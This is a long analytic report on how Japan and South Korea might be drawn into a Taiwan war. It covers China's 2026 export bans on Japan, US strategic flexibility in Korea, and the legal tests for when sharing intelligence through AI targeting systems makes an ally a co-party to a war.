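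The most dangerous moment came on 6 December, when J-15 fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* aimed their radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) records two incidents of intermittent radar use, one lasting about three minutes and the other, two hours later, about half an hour. A fighter may use its radar this way just to track another aircraft or because it is about to fire a missile, and the other pilot has little time to tell which.

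The Chinese navy said that Japanese aircraft had repeatedly come close to its training area and disrupted an exercise. According to Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025), it did not say whether its fighters had directed radar at Japanese jets. Chinese state media reported that the fleet had given notice of its training. Tokyo acknowledged in *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025) that a Japanese ship had received a short message from a Chinese vessel that day, but disputed the Chinese account.

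If a Japanese pilot had fired, or crashed while evading, Japan and China could have ended up in a fight unrelated to a blockade of Taiwan. Article V of the US-Japan security treaty would not automatically have applied, because the aircraft were over the open sea.

### The export bans of 2026

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of any "dual-use" item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, that could strengthen the Japanese military. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026) says the ban could cover rare earths, gallium, germanium, graphite, magnets and advanced manufacturing equipment. It compares the ban with China's rare earth restrictions during a 2010 dispute over islands. Since 2010 Japan has spent heavily on mines and refineries outside China, including $250 million for the Australian company Lynas, but in 2024 it still bought 63 percent of its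 imported rare earth metals from China.

Beijing then named companies on 24 February and again on 29 June. The June announcement put 20 Japanese organisations on a control list, which bars them from receiving any Chinese dual-use goods, and 20 more on a watch list. The control list includes several Mitsubishi group companies and the Japanese military's research institute, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). Exporters who want to supply a company on the watch list must submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not help the Japanese military, and officials have no deadline for deciding.

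The control list also bars people and companies outside China from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the listed organisations. The United States controls foreign companies' sales in the same way, and China copied this practice, which had caused much trouble for the Netherlands. A supplier in South Korea or Germany could now break Chinese law by selling a Chinese dual-use part to Mitsubishi.

Some trade had stopped before the ban. China last shipped dysprosium or terbium, which go into strong magnets for electric cars, to Japan in October 2025, just before the remark. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reported in June that China had exported none of some intermediate forms of tungsten, used in tools for car plants, since January. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports from Chinese customs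 data that exports of yttrium oxide fell 98 percent, from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. Manufacturers use yttrium in semiconductor equipment, so China's punishment for the remark also reached the AI coalition's supply chain.

These figures are dramatic partly because they cover the materials China chose to restrict. Shipments of light rare earths continued normally, and some tungsten and heavier rare earths still arrived as refined metal. Companies also drew down their stocks and recycled more. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from scrap. The Straits Times described the measures as milder than those of 2010 and apparently designed to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

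The pressure has given Japanese companies a reason to want better relations, but it has not made them leave China. The head of Sumitomo Electric, a large buyer of tungsten, said in June that Japan would need to talk to the Chinese government if the shortage continued. In an October 2026 survey by PwC Japan, 49 percent of companies planned to keep their Chinese operations as they were, up from 39 percent a year earlier. The share considering moving production or purchasing elsewhere fell from 26 to 23 percent.

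### Washington's support for Tokyo

Kanahara explains most clearly why a Japanese leader might want to sound committed. As Americans become less willing to fight abroad, Japan has to take on more of the burden in Asia to keep them there. Takaichi made a similar argument on television before the February 2026 election. In comments quoted by SpaceWar, she said the alliance would collapse if American forces acting with Japan came under attack and Japan "does nothing and runs home". She was using the danger of abandonment to defend a promise that could entangle Japan, which is the trade-off Snyder described.

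Washington did not reciprocate Japan's support. In late November 2025 President Trump spoke to Xi Jinping and, a few hours later, to Takaichi. Xinhua reported that Trump told Xi he understood how important Taiwan was to China, although ISPI notes that the White House account did not mention Taiwan. Ukranews relays a Reuters report that Trump asked Takaichi not to escalate the dispute.

The American government took three days to comment on the radar incident. A State Department spokesman then said that China's actions were "not conducive to regional peace and stability" and that American commitment to Japan was unwavering. The Washington Times (2025) called this muted, and pointed out that a statement from an unnamed spokesman carries less weight than one from a named official. Trump had said nothing in public about the incident or the remark, which frustrated Japanese officials, according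 to DT Next. In a call on 12 December, the two countries' defence ministers expressed "serious concern" about actions that raise regional tensions, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Telephone Conference (Summary)* (2025).

Tokyo's disappointment grew in 2026. By July, *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (Magnier, 2026) was describing "tepid support from Washington" and saying that Japan felt betrayed. Analysts in the article attributed the weak support to Trump's personality as much as to strategy. The Iran war was occupying American attention, and Trump wanted to protect his trade truce with Beijing.

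Trump did ask Takaichi to calm things down, and on a more favourable view Washington was restraining its ally in the way Snyder described. But she had already stopped discussing scenarios two weeks before the call, so he deserves little credit for that. American support still had some value if the Straits Times is right that Beijing limited its measures to avoid an American response, since that means Chinese officials thought Washington might defend Japan if they went too far.

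The remark was not a case of entrapment. Takaichi's government evidently expected more American help than it got, but nobody has shown that this expectation led her to speak. She was giving an unscripted answer to a persistent questioner, so the remark was unlikely to be a calculated risk. In any case, the United States stayed out of the dispute.

### The election and the polls

Beijing may have hoped that Japanese voters would turn on Takaichi. A diplomatic source said in Adnkronos' *China Likely to Stay Tough on Japan This Year* that Beijing had not expected her to keep high public support under pressure. Her party lacked a majority in parliament in November 2025, but she called an early election for February 2026 and won what ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026) calls a landslide. Chinese pressure evidently did not ruin her and may have helped her, as it helped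 South Korean politicians hostile to Beijing. But the result is weak evidence that voters wanted to fight over Taiwan, because people also vote on prices, taxes and personalities.

The Japanese public appears to have been split. A Kyodo poll taken on 15 and 16 November 2025, about a week after the remark, found about 49 percent in favour of Japan exercising its right to self-defence in a Taiwan conflict and about 44 percent against, according to Michigan Public's *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025). That article gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. In a poll of a thousand people, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The wording also matters because "a Taiwan conflict" could mean anything from a blockade of the island to a missile attack on an American ship with Japanese vessels nearby, and more people would probably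 support using force in the second case.

Many more Japanese fear involvement than oppose it. In a March 2022 poll cited by the Heritage Foundation, also without a sample size, 77 percent worried that a Taiwan crisis would spill over and affect Japan. Galic cites another poll in which 74 percent wanted their government to do something for peace and stability in the strait. Many people must have held both views. Someone who thinks the war will come to Japan anyway may support helping the Americans for that reason, so widespread fear does not mean that the public would refuse to help.

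### One year later

In November 2026 the Japanese and Chinese governments were still barely talking. Japan's ambassador in Beijing had asked for meetings at the Chinese Foreign Ministry for months without getting one. In September a Chinese Communist Party official told visiting Japanese lawmakers that Tokyo must first deal with the Taiwan issue "honestly and earnestly", according to Asia Times (2026). China's senior diplomat met Takeshi Iwaya, a former Japanese foreign minister, later that month. But Iwaya favours diplomacy with China and is not close to Takaichi, and an analyst quoted by Johnson and Yoshida thought his welcome underlined how bad top-level relations were.

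On 6 November 2026, a Chinese spokesman said that Japan had "not moved at all" in a year (Xinhua, *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings*, 2026). Two weeks later, Takaichi went to Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. She shook hands with Xi twice, once for ten seconds, and thanked him for the invitation. Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines* reports that he did not appear to reply and that she left without formal talks.

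China has failed to get the retraction it demanded. Rumi Aoyama, a China specialist at Waseda University, told Johnson and Yoshida that China's economic pressure and its campaign against Japan abroad had achieved little. Aoyama also thinks China is partly trying to hold back Takaichi's plans for higher military spending. If so, some of the pressure might have come even without her Taiwan remark.

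### Did the remark deter Beijing or only provoke it?

The case for deterrence rests on how much harder a war would be for China if Japan joined it. Matsuda (2025), in *Enhancing US-Japan Allied Deterrence Across the Taiwan Strait*, argues that the alliance deters by making a quick victory unlikely. Japan has put anti-ship missiles on its southwestern islands, and in March 2025 it set up a joint command meant to work closely with American forces. China has less to fear from these preparations if it thinks Japan would stay neutral. By this reasoning, Takaichi helped deterrence by telling Beijing not to count on Japanese neutrality. Adam Liff, a specialist on Japanese security quoted by Michigan Public, says Japanese leaders have tried for decades to show that they have a stake in Taiwan without promising any particular action.

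Critics think Takaichi gained nothing by giving up that useful vagueness. Yoshihide Soeya, a Japanese political scientist, called the remark "reckless" and thought it would please only her most conservative supporters. RSIS's *Takaichi’s Misplaced Hedging* (2026) argues that she lost credibility in Beijing by mixing tough talk with friendly gestures, and that American reassurance then proved unreliable.

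The remark probably added little to deterrence. Chinese planners could read the 2015 law and had heard Aso and Abe, so they must already have considered that Japan might fight. Takaichi's promise was also conditional on the United States fighting first. Weak American support makes that condition less likely to be met, so Washington's silence weakened the promise's deterrent effect as well as hurting feelings in Tokyo. Takaichi may even have shown Beijing how it could pressure Taiwan without drawing Japan in. A "quarantine", in which China's coast guard inspects ships bound for Taiwan without declaring a blockade, would look a lot like the civilian obstruction she said would not count. Galic adds that if the United States met a quarantine with force, Japan might not consider the American action legal and might be unable to support it. Washington would then complain that Japan had abandoned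 it.

Takaichi's refusal to take back the remark while factories ran short of tungsten and yttrium may have deterred Beijing more than the remark itself, because saying that Japan might fight required no sacrifice. By punishing Japan, Beijing gave her a chance to prove that she would accept losses over Taiwan.

A believable Japanese promise to join a war over Taiwan could make China less willing to start one, but it could also make the war worse by spreading it sooner. China has a reason to spare the bases in Japan as long as it thinks Japan might stay out. If it becomes sure that Japan will join as soon as American ships come under fire, it gains less by waiting, and its commanders may prefer to hit the bases on the first day.

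A year without an invasion is almost no evidence of which effect was stronger, since an invasion was very unlikely in any case. Chinese exercises are slightly better evidence. In late December 2025, less than two months after the remark, China practised seizing and blockading Taiwan in exercises involving 130 aircraft. This suggests that the remark had not deterred Beijing, but Washington had just announced an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan, and Beijing may have been responding to that. A lasting shift from blockade drills to coast guard inspections would be better evidence that China took the prime minister's remark seriously. Exercises that rehearse strikes on Okinawa would suggest that China expects Japan to fight and plans to strike first.

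CSIS calls China's export ban a "warning shot" to countries that might support Taiwan. If leaders in Australia, South Korea or the Philippines say noticeably less about the island, Beijing will have gained something from punishing Japan even if Tokyo doesn't retract the remark. According to Wang in *Why Beijing has struggled to rally Asia against Japan*, China has so far had difficulty turning the region against Tokyo because many Asian countries share Japan's worries and would rather stay neutral.

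The best evidence would be records of what Xi's advisers told him, which outsiders will not see for decades, if ever. For now, the costs to Japan are visible in customs data while the benefit is a guess, so the critics have the stronger case about the remark, though perhaps not about the refusal to withdraw it. The next test is Japan's revision of its three main security documents, due by the end of December 2026. If the new documents include plans and funding for defending American ships near Taiwan, Beijing will have firmer evidence of Japan's intentions than an unscripted answer in a budget committee, and Washington will have to decide whether to endorse the documents publicly.

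## South Korea and the use of US forces there in a Taiwan war

South Korean leaders have mostly avoided discussing a war over Taiwan, although their country hosts about 28,500 American troops whom Washington might want to use in one. Their caution has helped them escape the kind of punishment that China inflicted on Japan after Takaichi said in what circumstances Japan might fight over Taiwan. But it has given them little say over the American forces. In 2026 the United States moved air-defence missiles out of South Korea for its war with Iran, over the objections of President Lee Jae-myung's government.

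### The 1953 treaty and the 2006 understanding

The mutual defence treaty of 1953 leaves out Taiwan but covers Guam, an American island in the Pacific with large air and naval bases. China would have good reason to strike Guam in a war over Taiwan, and South Korea would then have to decide how to "meet the common danger". The wording is loose enough that Seoul could probably satisfy it by supplying fuel and ammunition, but it could hardly claim that the war did not concern it.

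Under Article IV of the US-South Korea Mutual Defense Treaty, the United States may keep forces "in and about" South Korea "as determined by mutual agreement". The article doesn't limit what those forces may do elsewhere. South Korea also has no published equivalent of the 1960 notes that require Washington to consult Tokyo before flying combat missions from Japan.

This gap began to matter in 2004, when Washington sent about 3,600 troops from South Korea to Iraq. According to the Lowy Institute's *OPCON* (October 2026), the move raised fears of weaker deterrence at home and unwanted involvement in wars abroad. In January 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Foreign Minister Ban Ki-moon tried to settle the matter in a joint statement, published in the U.S. Department of State's *United States and the Republic of Korea Launch Strategic Consultation* (2006). South Korea accepted the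 need for "strategic flexibility", meaning the use of US forces based there for missions off the peninsula. The United States said it respected South Korea's position that it would not become involved in a conflict in Northeast Asia "against the will of the Korean people".

The two governments can read this text differently. American officials can read it as permission to send their own forces anywhere, as long as they do not make South Korean troops join them. South Korean officials can argue that their country is also "involved" if American aircraft take off from its bases to bomb Chinese ships. The ministers did not define involvement, decide who would speak for the Korean people, or require Washington to ask first. The American commitment is also weaker than it sounds, because a government can respect a position and still act against it.

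### How a Taiwan war could reach Korea

| Event | Would Seoul have to agree? |
|---|---|
| US troops or weapons leave South Korea and fight from somewhere else | No, judging by what happened in 2026 |
| US aircraft or missiles attack Chinese forces directly from South Korea | Disputed, and no published rule requires Washington to ask |
| China strikes US bases in South Korea | No |
| North Korea attacks while US forces are busy | No |
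| South Korean troops or warships join the war | Yes, and parliament must approve |
| South Korean companies supply arms to US forces | Yes, because arms exports need a licence |
| South Korean companies stop selling memory chips to China | Partly, because US export rules already reach some of these sales |

General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in South Korea, told senators in April 2026 that their location gave them a "positional advantage" inside the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The advantage is smaller in a war over Taiwan itself. Osan, the main American air base near Seoul, is about 900 miles from Taipei, more than twice as far as the American base at Kadena on Okinawa. Osan is much closer to Beijing and to the ports of China's northern fleet. American planners might therefore value South Korea mostly as a place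 to threaten northern China or to draw reinforcements from. Threatening northern China would alarm Beijing far more than drawing reinforcements would.

South Korea's exposure would also depend on whether the aircraft kept using its bases. Fighters that moved to Japan and fought from there would expose it less than fighters that attacked Chinese ships and came back to Osan to reload. Seoul might tolerate the move to Japan while trying to forbid attacks from Osan.

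Osan is only about 240 miles from the Chinese coast. In his written testimony, *Statement of General Xavier T. Brunson*, Brunson (2026) presents it as a strength that his forces are already inside the zone from which China hopes to exclude US forces. They are also well within range of Chinese missiles. A strike on Osan would be an attack on South Korean territory, so the country would be at war whatever its people thought about Taiwan. China would have less reason to strike if Seoul had barred combat flights, although Chinese commanders might not trust the ban to last.

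North Korea could make a Taiwan war worse even if China did not ask it to. American strategists call the danger of enemies in different places acting together the "simultaneity problem", and Brunson lists it among the main challenges for the alliance. The Lowy Institute also warns that Pyongyang might take advantage of American distraction. North Korea's army has gained experience by sending more than 10,000 troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine. A limited North Korean provocation might keep American forces on the peninsula and away from Taiwan, so China could welcome one even if it did not want a second war next door.

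Washington would also want help from South Korean industry. Brunson is setting up what he calls a regional sustainment hub, which would use South Korean companies to maintain American equipment close to a possible war. These companies have already worked on four US Navy support ships. Lami Kim of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in The Korea Times' *US troops in S. Korea must be ready for missions beyond peninsula* (2026), says that South Korean arms makers could help refill American stockpiles if a war dragged on. A shipyard that returns damaged ships to the war is a military target, though many South Koreans probably see this kind of help as safer than fighting. China has already punished a shipbuilder for less. In October 2025 it barred dealings with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for assisting a US trade investigation,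 then suspended the ban a month later.

### Memory chips in a crisis

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. They also make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need beside them to run at full speed. Much of the work of attaching this memory to the processors happens in Taiwan, so a war there would leave the two companies without buyers for a lot of their memory.

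If the war spread to Korea, the coalition would also lose an essential supplier of memory chips. TSMC's factories in Arizona reduce the dependence on Taiwan, but the processors they make still need memory. Korean chip plants could stop working without being hit, because they need constant electricity and South Korea imports nearly all its fuel. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said at the April hearing that reserves of liquefied natural gas among US partners in the region would last for weeks (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

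Washington and Beijing would both press Samsung and SK Hynix. Since December 2024, Washington has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea with American technology. In a crisis, it would probably want to cut off ordinary memory too. Beijing could respond by taking over the large plants that Samsung runs in Xi'an and SK Hynix runs in Wuxi. Washington also has leverage over those plants because they need American licences to bring in new equipment.

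South Korea's memory chips give it some protection from Chinese retaliation. China spared them during the THAAD dispute and might do so again early in a Taiwan war. This protection will shrink as Chinese memory makers improve, and it would disappear if Seoul joined an American embargo, because China would then have no Korean supply left to lose.

### What Lee and Washington have said since 2025

Lee has been unusually frank about wanting to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. In 2024, as opposition leader, he suggested that South Korea should avoid taking sides. When Time magazine asked during the 2025 presidential campaign whether he would help the island, he said he would think about it when aliens were about to invade the Earth. He became more careful once in office. On his way to Washington that August, he told reporters that his government could not easily agree to strategic flexibility.

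American officials were openly asking for strategic flexibility by then. Brunson said the same month that it would be central to "alliance modernization". The US defence strategy of January 2026 gave South Korea "primary responsibility" for deterring the North, with "critical but more limited" American support. In October Lieutenant General Joseph Hilbert, who commands the US Army's forces in South Korea, said it would be "irresponsible to focus myopically" on threats there, but also that defending South Korea was still his command's main job.

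Trump and Lee met at Gyeongju in October 2025, and their governments set out the results two weeks later in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). Lee planned to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP. According to Newspim, a South Korean news agency, his government also planned to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030, and Trump approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The leaders stressed peace in the Taiwan Strait and opposed any one-sided change to the status quo, but did not say what either country would do if one occurred.

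The two governments dealt with strategic flexibility in two sentences, quoted by Financial News (2025), that left the question open after nearly twenty years. The United States would strengthen its conventional forces against "all regional threats to the alliance", and both sides would "reaffirm the relevant understandings since 2006". Washington could use the first sentence as a reason to prepare for China, and Lee could use the second to say that the old limits still applied.

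Lee has put much more effort into regaining wartime operational control, or OPCON. If war broke out on the peninsula today, an American general would command the two countries' combined forces. South Korean liberals have long wanted a South Korean general to take over, and Lee wants this to happen before his term ends in 2030. Yi (2026), in *Why Lee is pushing to regain wartime OPCON within his term*, links the urgency to Trump's wish to reduce American commitments. AsiaOne's *South Korean president says country capable of taking back wartime command* (2026) reports Lee's claim on 19 October that the country was fully ready. The Pentagon replied the next day that the transfer still depended on agreed conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Pentagon reaffirms conditions-based OPCON transition to S. Korea amid debate over timing* (2026). Brunson had told senators in April that "political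 expediency" must not get ahead of those conditions.

The timetable has slipped since then. Lee's defence minister hoped to agree on a target year for the transfer by the end of 2026, but the two governments postponed until early 2027 the annual meeting where they would have made progress on it. In *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*, Bahk (2026) thinks the delay will probably set the transfer back. Bahk (2026) reports in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* that the allies have at least finished the assessment for the second of three stages.

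A transfer would do little to keep US forces in South Korea out of a Taiwan war. The Lowy Institute points out that it would put a South Korean in charge of defending the peninsula without giving Seoul authority over American forces that leave it. It might even make it easier for those forces to leave. Washington can support the transfer because it frees American troops for other wars, while Lee supports it because it gives South Korea more control at home.

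### Air-defence weapons leave for the Iran war

Strategic flexibility faced a test in March 2026, when reports spread that the United States was sending Patriot air-defence missiles from South Korea to the Middle East. Lee told his cabinet on 10 March that his government had objected but was in no position to make demands (Kim and Shim, 2026, *South Korea says it cannot stop US forces from redeploying weapons*). He added that South Korea could still deter the North, which it greatly outspends on defence.

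Some early reports overstated how much missile-defense equipment was leaving South Korea. DW repeated a Washington Post story that whole Patriot and THAAD batteries were leaving. Brunson told senators in April that no THAAD system had left the country. He had moved launchers to Osan so that crews could prepare interceptors for shipment, and the interceptors were still there. He admitted that some radars sent abroad before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 had not come back. All six THAAD launchers had returned to their usual base by June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026).

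Launchers are of limited use without interceptors, however. The South Korean site iNews24, citing a New York Times report from August, says American forces had fired more than 1,500 Patriot interceptors in the Iran war and had fewer than 1,700 left. Replacing those fired would take over two years. To cover the shortage, the United States had moved hundreds of air-defence missiles from Asia, including some from South Korea, and an American official feared that US troops there would be more vulnerable in a clash with the North. The Pentagon denied that it was short of weapons.

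This was at most a partial abandonment. The troops stayed, and the North did not attack. Rowe (2026), in *South Korea praises 'friendly relationship' between Trump and Kim Jong Un*, says Trump reduced the American military presence that August, but he cut back a joint exercise, and about 28,500 troops were still there in October. The cut did show how little warning Seoul gets. Rowe suggests that Trump wanted an opening for talks with Kim. Chun (2026), in *Trump endangers alliance, security*, links the cut instead to Trump's disappointment with South Korea, at a time when Washington expects allies to do more about problems it considers important.

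The episode is still relevant to a war over Taiwan. South Korea had endured Chinese retaliation for hosting the THAAD battery, and Washington then prepared to ship the battery's interceptors to another region over Seoul's objections. A war with China would require far more air defence than a war with Iran and would be much closer to Korea, so Seoul should expect to lose more of the US air defences on its territory.

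For South Korea, strategic flexibility increases the risks of both abandonment and entanglement. Its defences are weaker when American forces leave for Taiwan, and the war may also spread to South Korea if those forces fight from its bases.

### Should Seoul commit itself early?

Supporters of an early commitment can argue that military planners need one. At the April hearing, Senator Roger Wicker raised the idea of "unfettered" access to close allies' bases. Paparo called it sensible to seek assurances in advance, but he expected each government to make its real decision when the "unforgiving hour" came. If Seoul took a week to decide, the most important part of the fighting might already be over. A clear promise would also force China to plan for more bases and more enemies, and it might earn South Korea some goodwill in Washington, where officials increasingly expect allies to give something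 back.

Trade and geography give South Korea reasons to stay ambiguous about the use of US forces there in a Taiwan war. Exports to China were worth about 7 percent of South Korea's GDP in 2024, compared with about 3 percent of Japan's, so the same Chinese sanctions would do more damage to South Korea. Seoul also lies within range of North Korean artillery, and Lee wants China's help in reopening talks with Pyongyang. A South Korean president who offends Beijing may lose whatever restraint China exercises over the North, in addition to the trade and meetings that a Japanese prime minister would lose.

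Japan has stronger reasons than South Korea to prepare for a Taiwan war. It is much closer to Taiwan, and China might attack the American bases on Okinawa whatever Japan said, because they would be so useful in the war. South Korea has a better chance of staying out. It also has fewer legal provisions for joining, with no equivalent of Japan's law on survival-threatening situations.

Japan's right to be consulted may be weaker than it seems. In March 2026, two American destroyers based at Yokosuka were supporting the war against Iran, and the leader of Japan's main opposition party complained that Japan had not agreed to host ships for that purpose. The Japanese government did not comment.

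South Koreans seem to favour limited support for American forces in a Taiwan conflict. In a 2022 survey by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo and the East Asia Institute, a Seoul think tank, more people wanted to give those forces rear-area support than wanted either to fight beside them or to stay out. The survey took place four years before the Iran war, and support may appeal less to people who have since seen air-defence missiles leave the country.

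Seoul probably does best to stay vague about whether it would allow combat flights from its bases, because China has more reason not to attack those bases while Seoul might still refuse. It gains much less by staying vague about procedure, because without rules on when Washington must consult it and how many interceptors must stay in Korea, American commanders will decide both themselves. Seoul could ask for such rules in return for a firm promise of repairs and supplies, which Beijing would probably find easier to accept than a promise to fight. Washington may refuse anything that resembles a veto. The defence ministers plan to meet in Washington in December and again in early 2027, but Lee's government is preparing to spend those meetings on operational control (OPCON), which would leave it with no more say over a Taiwan war than it has now.

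## Sharing intelligence and AI targeting data in Ukraine and the Iran war

Tokyo and Seoul have worried mostly about American aircraft fighting a Taiwan war from their bases. An ally can also give the United States targeting data, which causes much less public argument. In recent wars, opponents have responded very differently to intelligence sharing than to the hosting of bases. The United States and other NATO countries told Ukraine where to find Russian forces, and Russia did not bomb them for it. Several Gulf states promised to stay out of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, but Iran started firing at American bases on their territory within hours.

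### Four legal questions about helping in a war

International lawyers ask four separate questions about a country that helps another to fight.

| Question | What can count | What the opponent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Has the country used force? | Joining an attack, or perhaps letting an ally launch one from its territory | Use force in self-defence, if the act is grave enough to be an armed attack |
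| Has it assisted an unlawful act? | Helping with an attack while knowing the facts that make it unlawful | Demand that the help stop, seek compensation and retaliate without force |
| Has it breached neutrality? | Giving one side supplies, passage or bases | Protest and, on an older view, use force against enemy troops whom the host will not stop |
| Has it become a co-party? | Taking a direct and coordinated part in the fighting | Treat its troops as lawful targets under the laws of war, though attacking the country at all may still be unlawful |

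A co-party is a state that counts in law as having joined another state's armed conflict. Politicians tend to fear this label most, because they assume it would entitle the enemy to attack their country. *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024) explains that a state that helps the victim of an attack may become a co-party, but the attacker gains no right to strike it. Russia therefore had no lawful reason to attack Ukraine's suppliers, however much they helped. The countries that helped the United States against Iran were in a weaker legal position, because most international lawyers think the American and Israeli attack was illegal.

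Even unlawful help does not always justify a military response. Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, consider a Gulf state that lets American forces move fuel and weapons through its bases but not launch attacks from them. Iran could demand compensation from that state or suspend its treaties with it, but could not lawfully bomb it. If the Americans launched attacks from a base, Iran would have a strong argument for striking that base, though not the host's airports or hotels.

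Strict neutrality was not realistic for the Gulf states, since it would have required them to close the bases and intern the American troops. Many lawyers therefore recognise a middle position called non-belligerency. Italy and Germany took this position in 2003, when they let American forces use their bases for the Iraq war but did not fight. Wentker and colleagues add that the law of neutrality exists to contain wars, so treating every state that breaches it as a party to the war would defeat its purpose.

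### How close to the fighting must the help be?

No treaty defines a co-party, so lawyers have proposed tests. Wentker and colleagues require that the help be directly connected to hostilities, meaning acts that harm the enemy, and that the helper and its partner coordinate those acts to some degree. The helper must know how its partner will use the help, but it does not have to want to join the war.

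In *Are We at War?* (Articles of War, 2022), Michael Schmitt, who teaches law at West Point, weighs four factors in judging whether a helper becomes a co-party to a conflict: whether it intended to contribute to specific operations, how much those operations benefited, how integral the help was to them, and how soon the partner used it. An ally that knew, but did not intend, that its data would guide a strike might therefore be a co-party under the Wentker test but not under Schmitt's.

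The two tests agree in most cases. The table applies them to different kinds of intelligence. The row on a live shared picture is an inference, because neither work discusses one in these terms.

| Intelligence | Co-party for Wentker and colleagues? | Co-party for Schmitt? |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning of an invasion | No | No |
| Routine reports on the enemy's strength | No | No |
| A live shared picture of enemy movements | Only if it feeds specific operations that the partners coordinate | Only if the sender means it to help specific operations |
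| A warning that lets the partner escape one particular strike | Probably | Yes |
| The location of one target for one strike | Yes | Yes |

Other lawyers would set the threshold for becoming a party to a war much higher or lower. According to Schmitt, the British jurist Christopher Greenwood thought that intelligence support never makes a state a party, and *Co-belligerency*, from the French defence research institute IRSEM, takes a similar view. Opinio Juris' *U.S. and Allied Involvement in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022) argues that any significant operational, logistical or intelligence support is enough, and that Ukraine's main suppliers had therefore already joined the war.

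Marko Milanovic, a leading scholar of intelligence sharing, also distinguishes between types of intelligence, but he thinks every test depends on an unstated judgment about how close the help must be to the harm. Wentker, replying to him in *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, concedes that the answers "remain, well, approximate".

Lawyers and governments are also inconsistent about whether providing bases makes a state a party to a war. The United States counted Kuwait and Qatar as co-parties in the 2003 Iraq war, partly because they let American forces attack from their territory. In 2022, experts appointed through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found that Belarus had not become a party to the Ukraine war merely by letting Russia invade from its soil. A government can't reliably predict from these precedents whether it would be a co-party.

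### Pooled data and AI targeting

The tests were easier to apply when one country handed another a report or a set of coordinates. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, displays data from many sources on one screen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Maven's AI tools help staff to identify objects, compare courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate damage to civilians. How much the system does alone varies by task.

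American forces reportedly used Maven in the Iran war and claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds but that humans would always make the final decisions. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The paper does not report that allied data went into the American system during the war. But allies already share intelligence closely. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Milanovic, 2021) describes how they run joint intelligence centres and give each other direct access to their databases. A system like Maven becomes more useful as allies connect more of these databases.

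Wentker's answer depends on who operates the system. If Japan ran it and sent the United States a list of targets for an operation, that would be ordinary targeting intelligence and could make Japan a co-party. If Japan supplied the software and the United States ran it, Japan would be in the same position as a country that supplies a weapon. A shared system in which every member adds data and several draw targets from it fits neither description well.

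An ally that contributes to such a system may not know which strikes used its data. That could keep it from being a co-party, since both tests require a link to specific operations. A country might thus stay outside the war while sending a steady stream of radar data, but join it by sending a single set of coordinates, even if the stream helps far more. Wentker suggests that lawyers may need to give more weight to the original decision to switch on an automated system, but he doubts that such a general decision can settle everything. That decision should still count for a good deal, because a government that connects its sensors to a targeting system knows what the data are for.

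Allies that share targeting data may also share responsibility for mistakes. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, where Iran says at least 168 people died. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reportedly found that American forces had carried out the strike using outdated data. If an ally had supplied that data, it might have unknowingly assisted an unlawful act.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ally would have to know to be complicit. Kudrin (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran War*, reads the scholarship as requiring actual knowledge, not just that the ally should have known. Milanovic argues in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* that wilful blindness can also be enough, so allies can't protect themselves by deliberately not asking.

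Continuous help is also harder to stop. In late 2025 Britain reportedly withheld some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it feared the United States would use it for unlawful strikes. O'Neill's *The quiet rebalance in transatlantic intelligence* quotes Schmitt, Milanovic and Ryan Goodman, who called narrowing intelligence sharing in this way "a sensible decision" in law. Britain could withhold selectively because it knew which information led to which strikes. Once data are pooled, an ally can do the same only if the system records where each item came from and what it may be used for.

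An enemy will know even less than the contributor. Wentker expects coordination between AI systems to be hard to see from outside, and an enemy that cannot tell which members helped with a strike may well assume all of them did.

### What Washington told Ukraine, and what it held back

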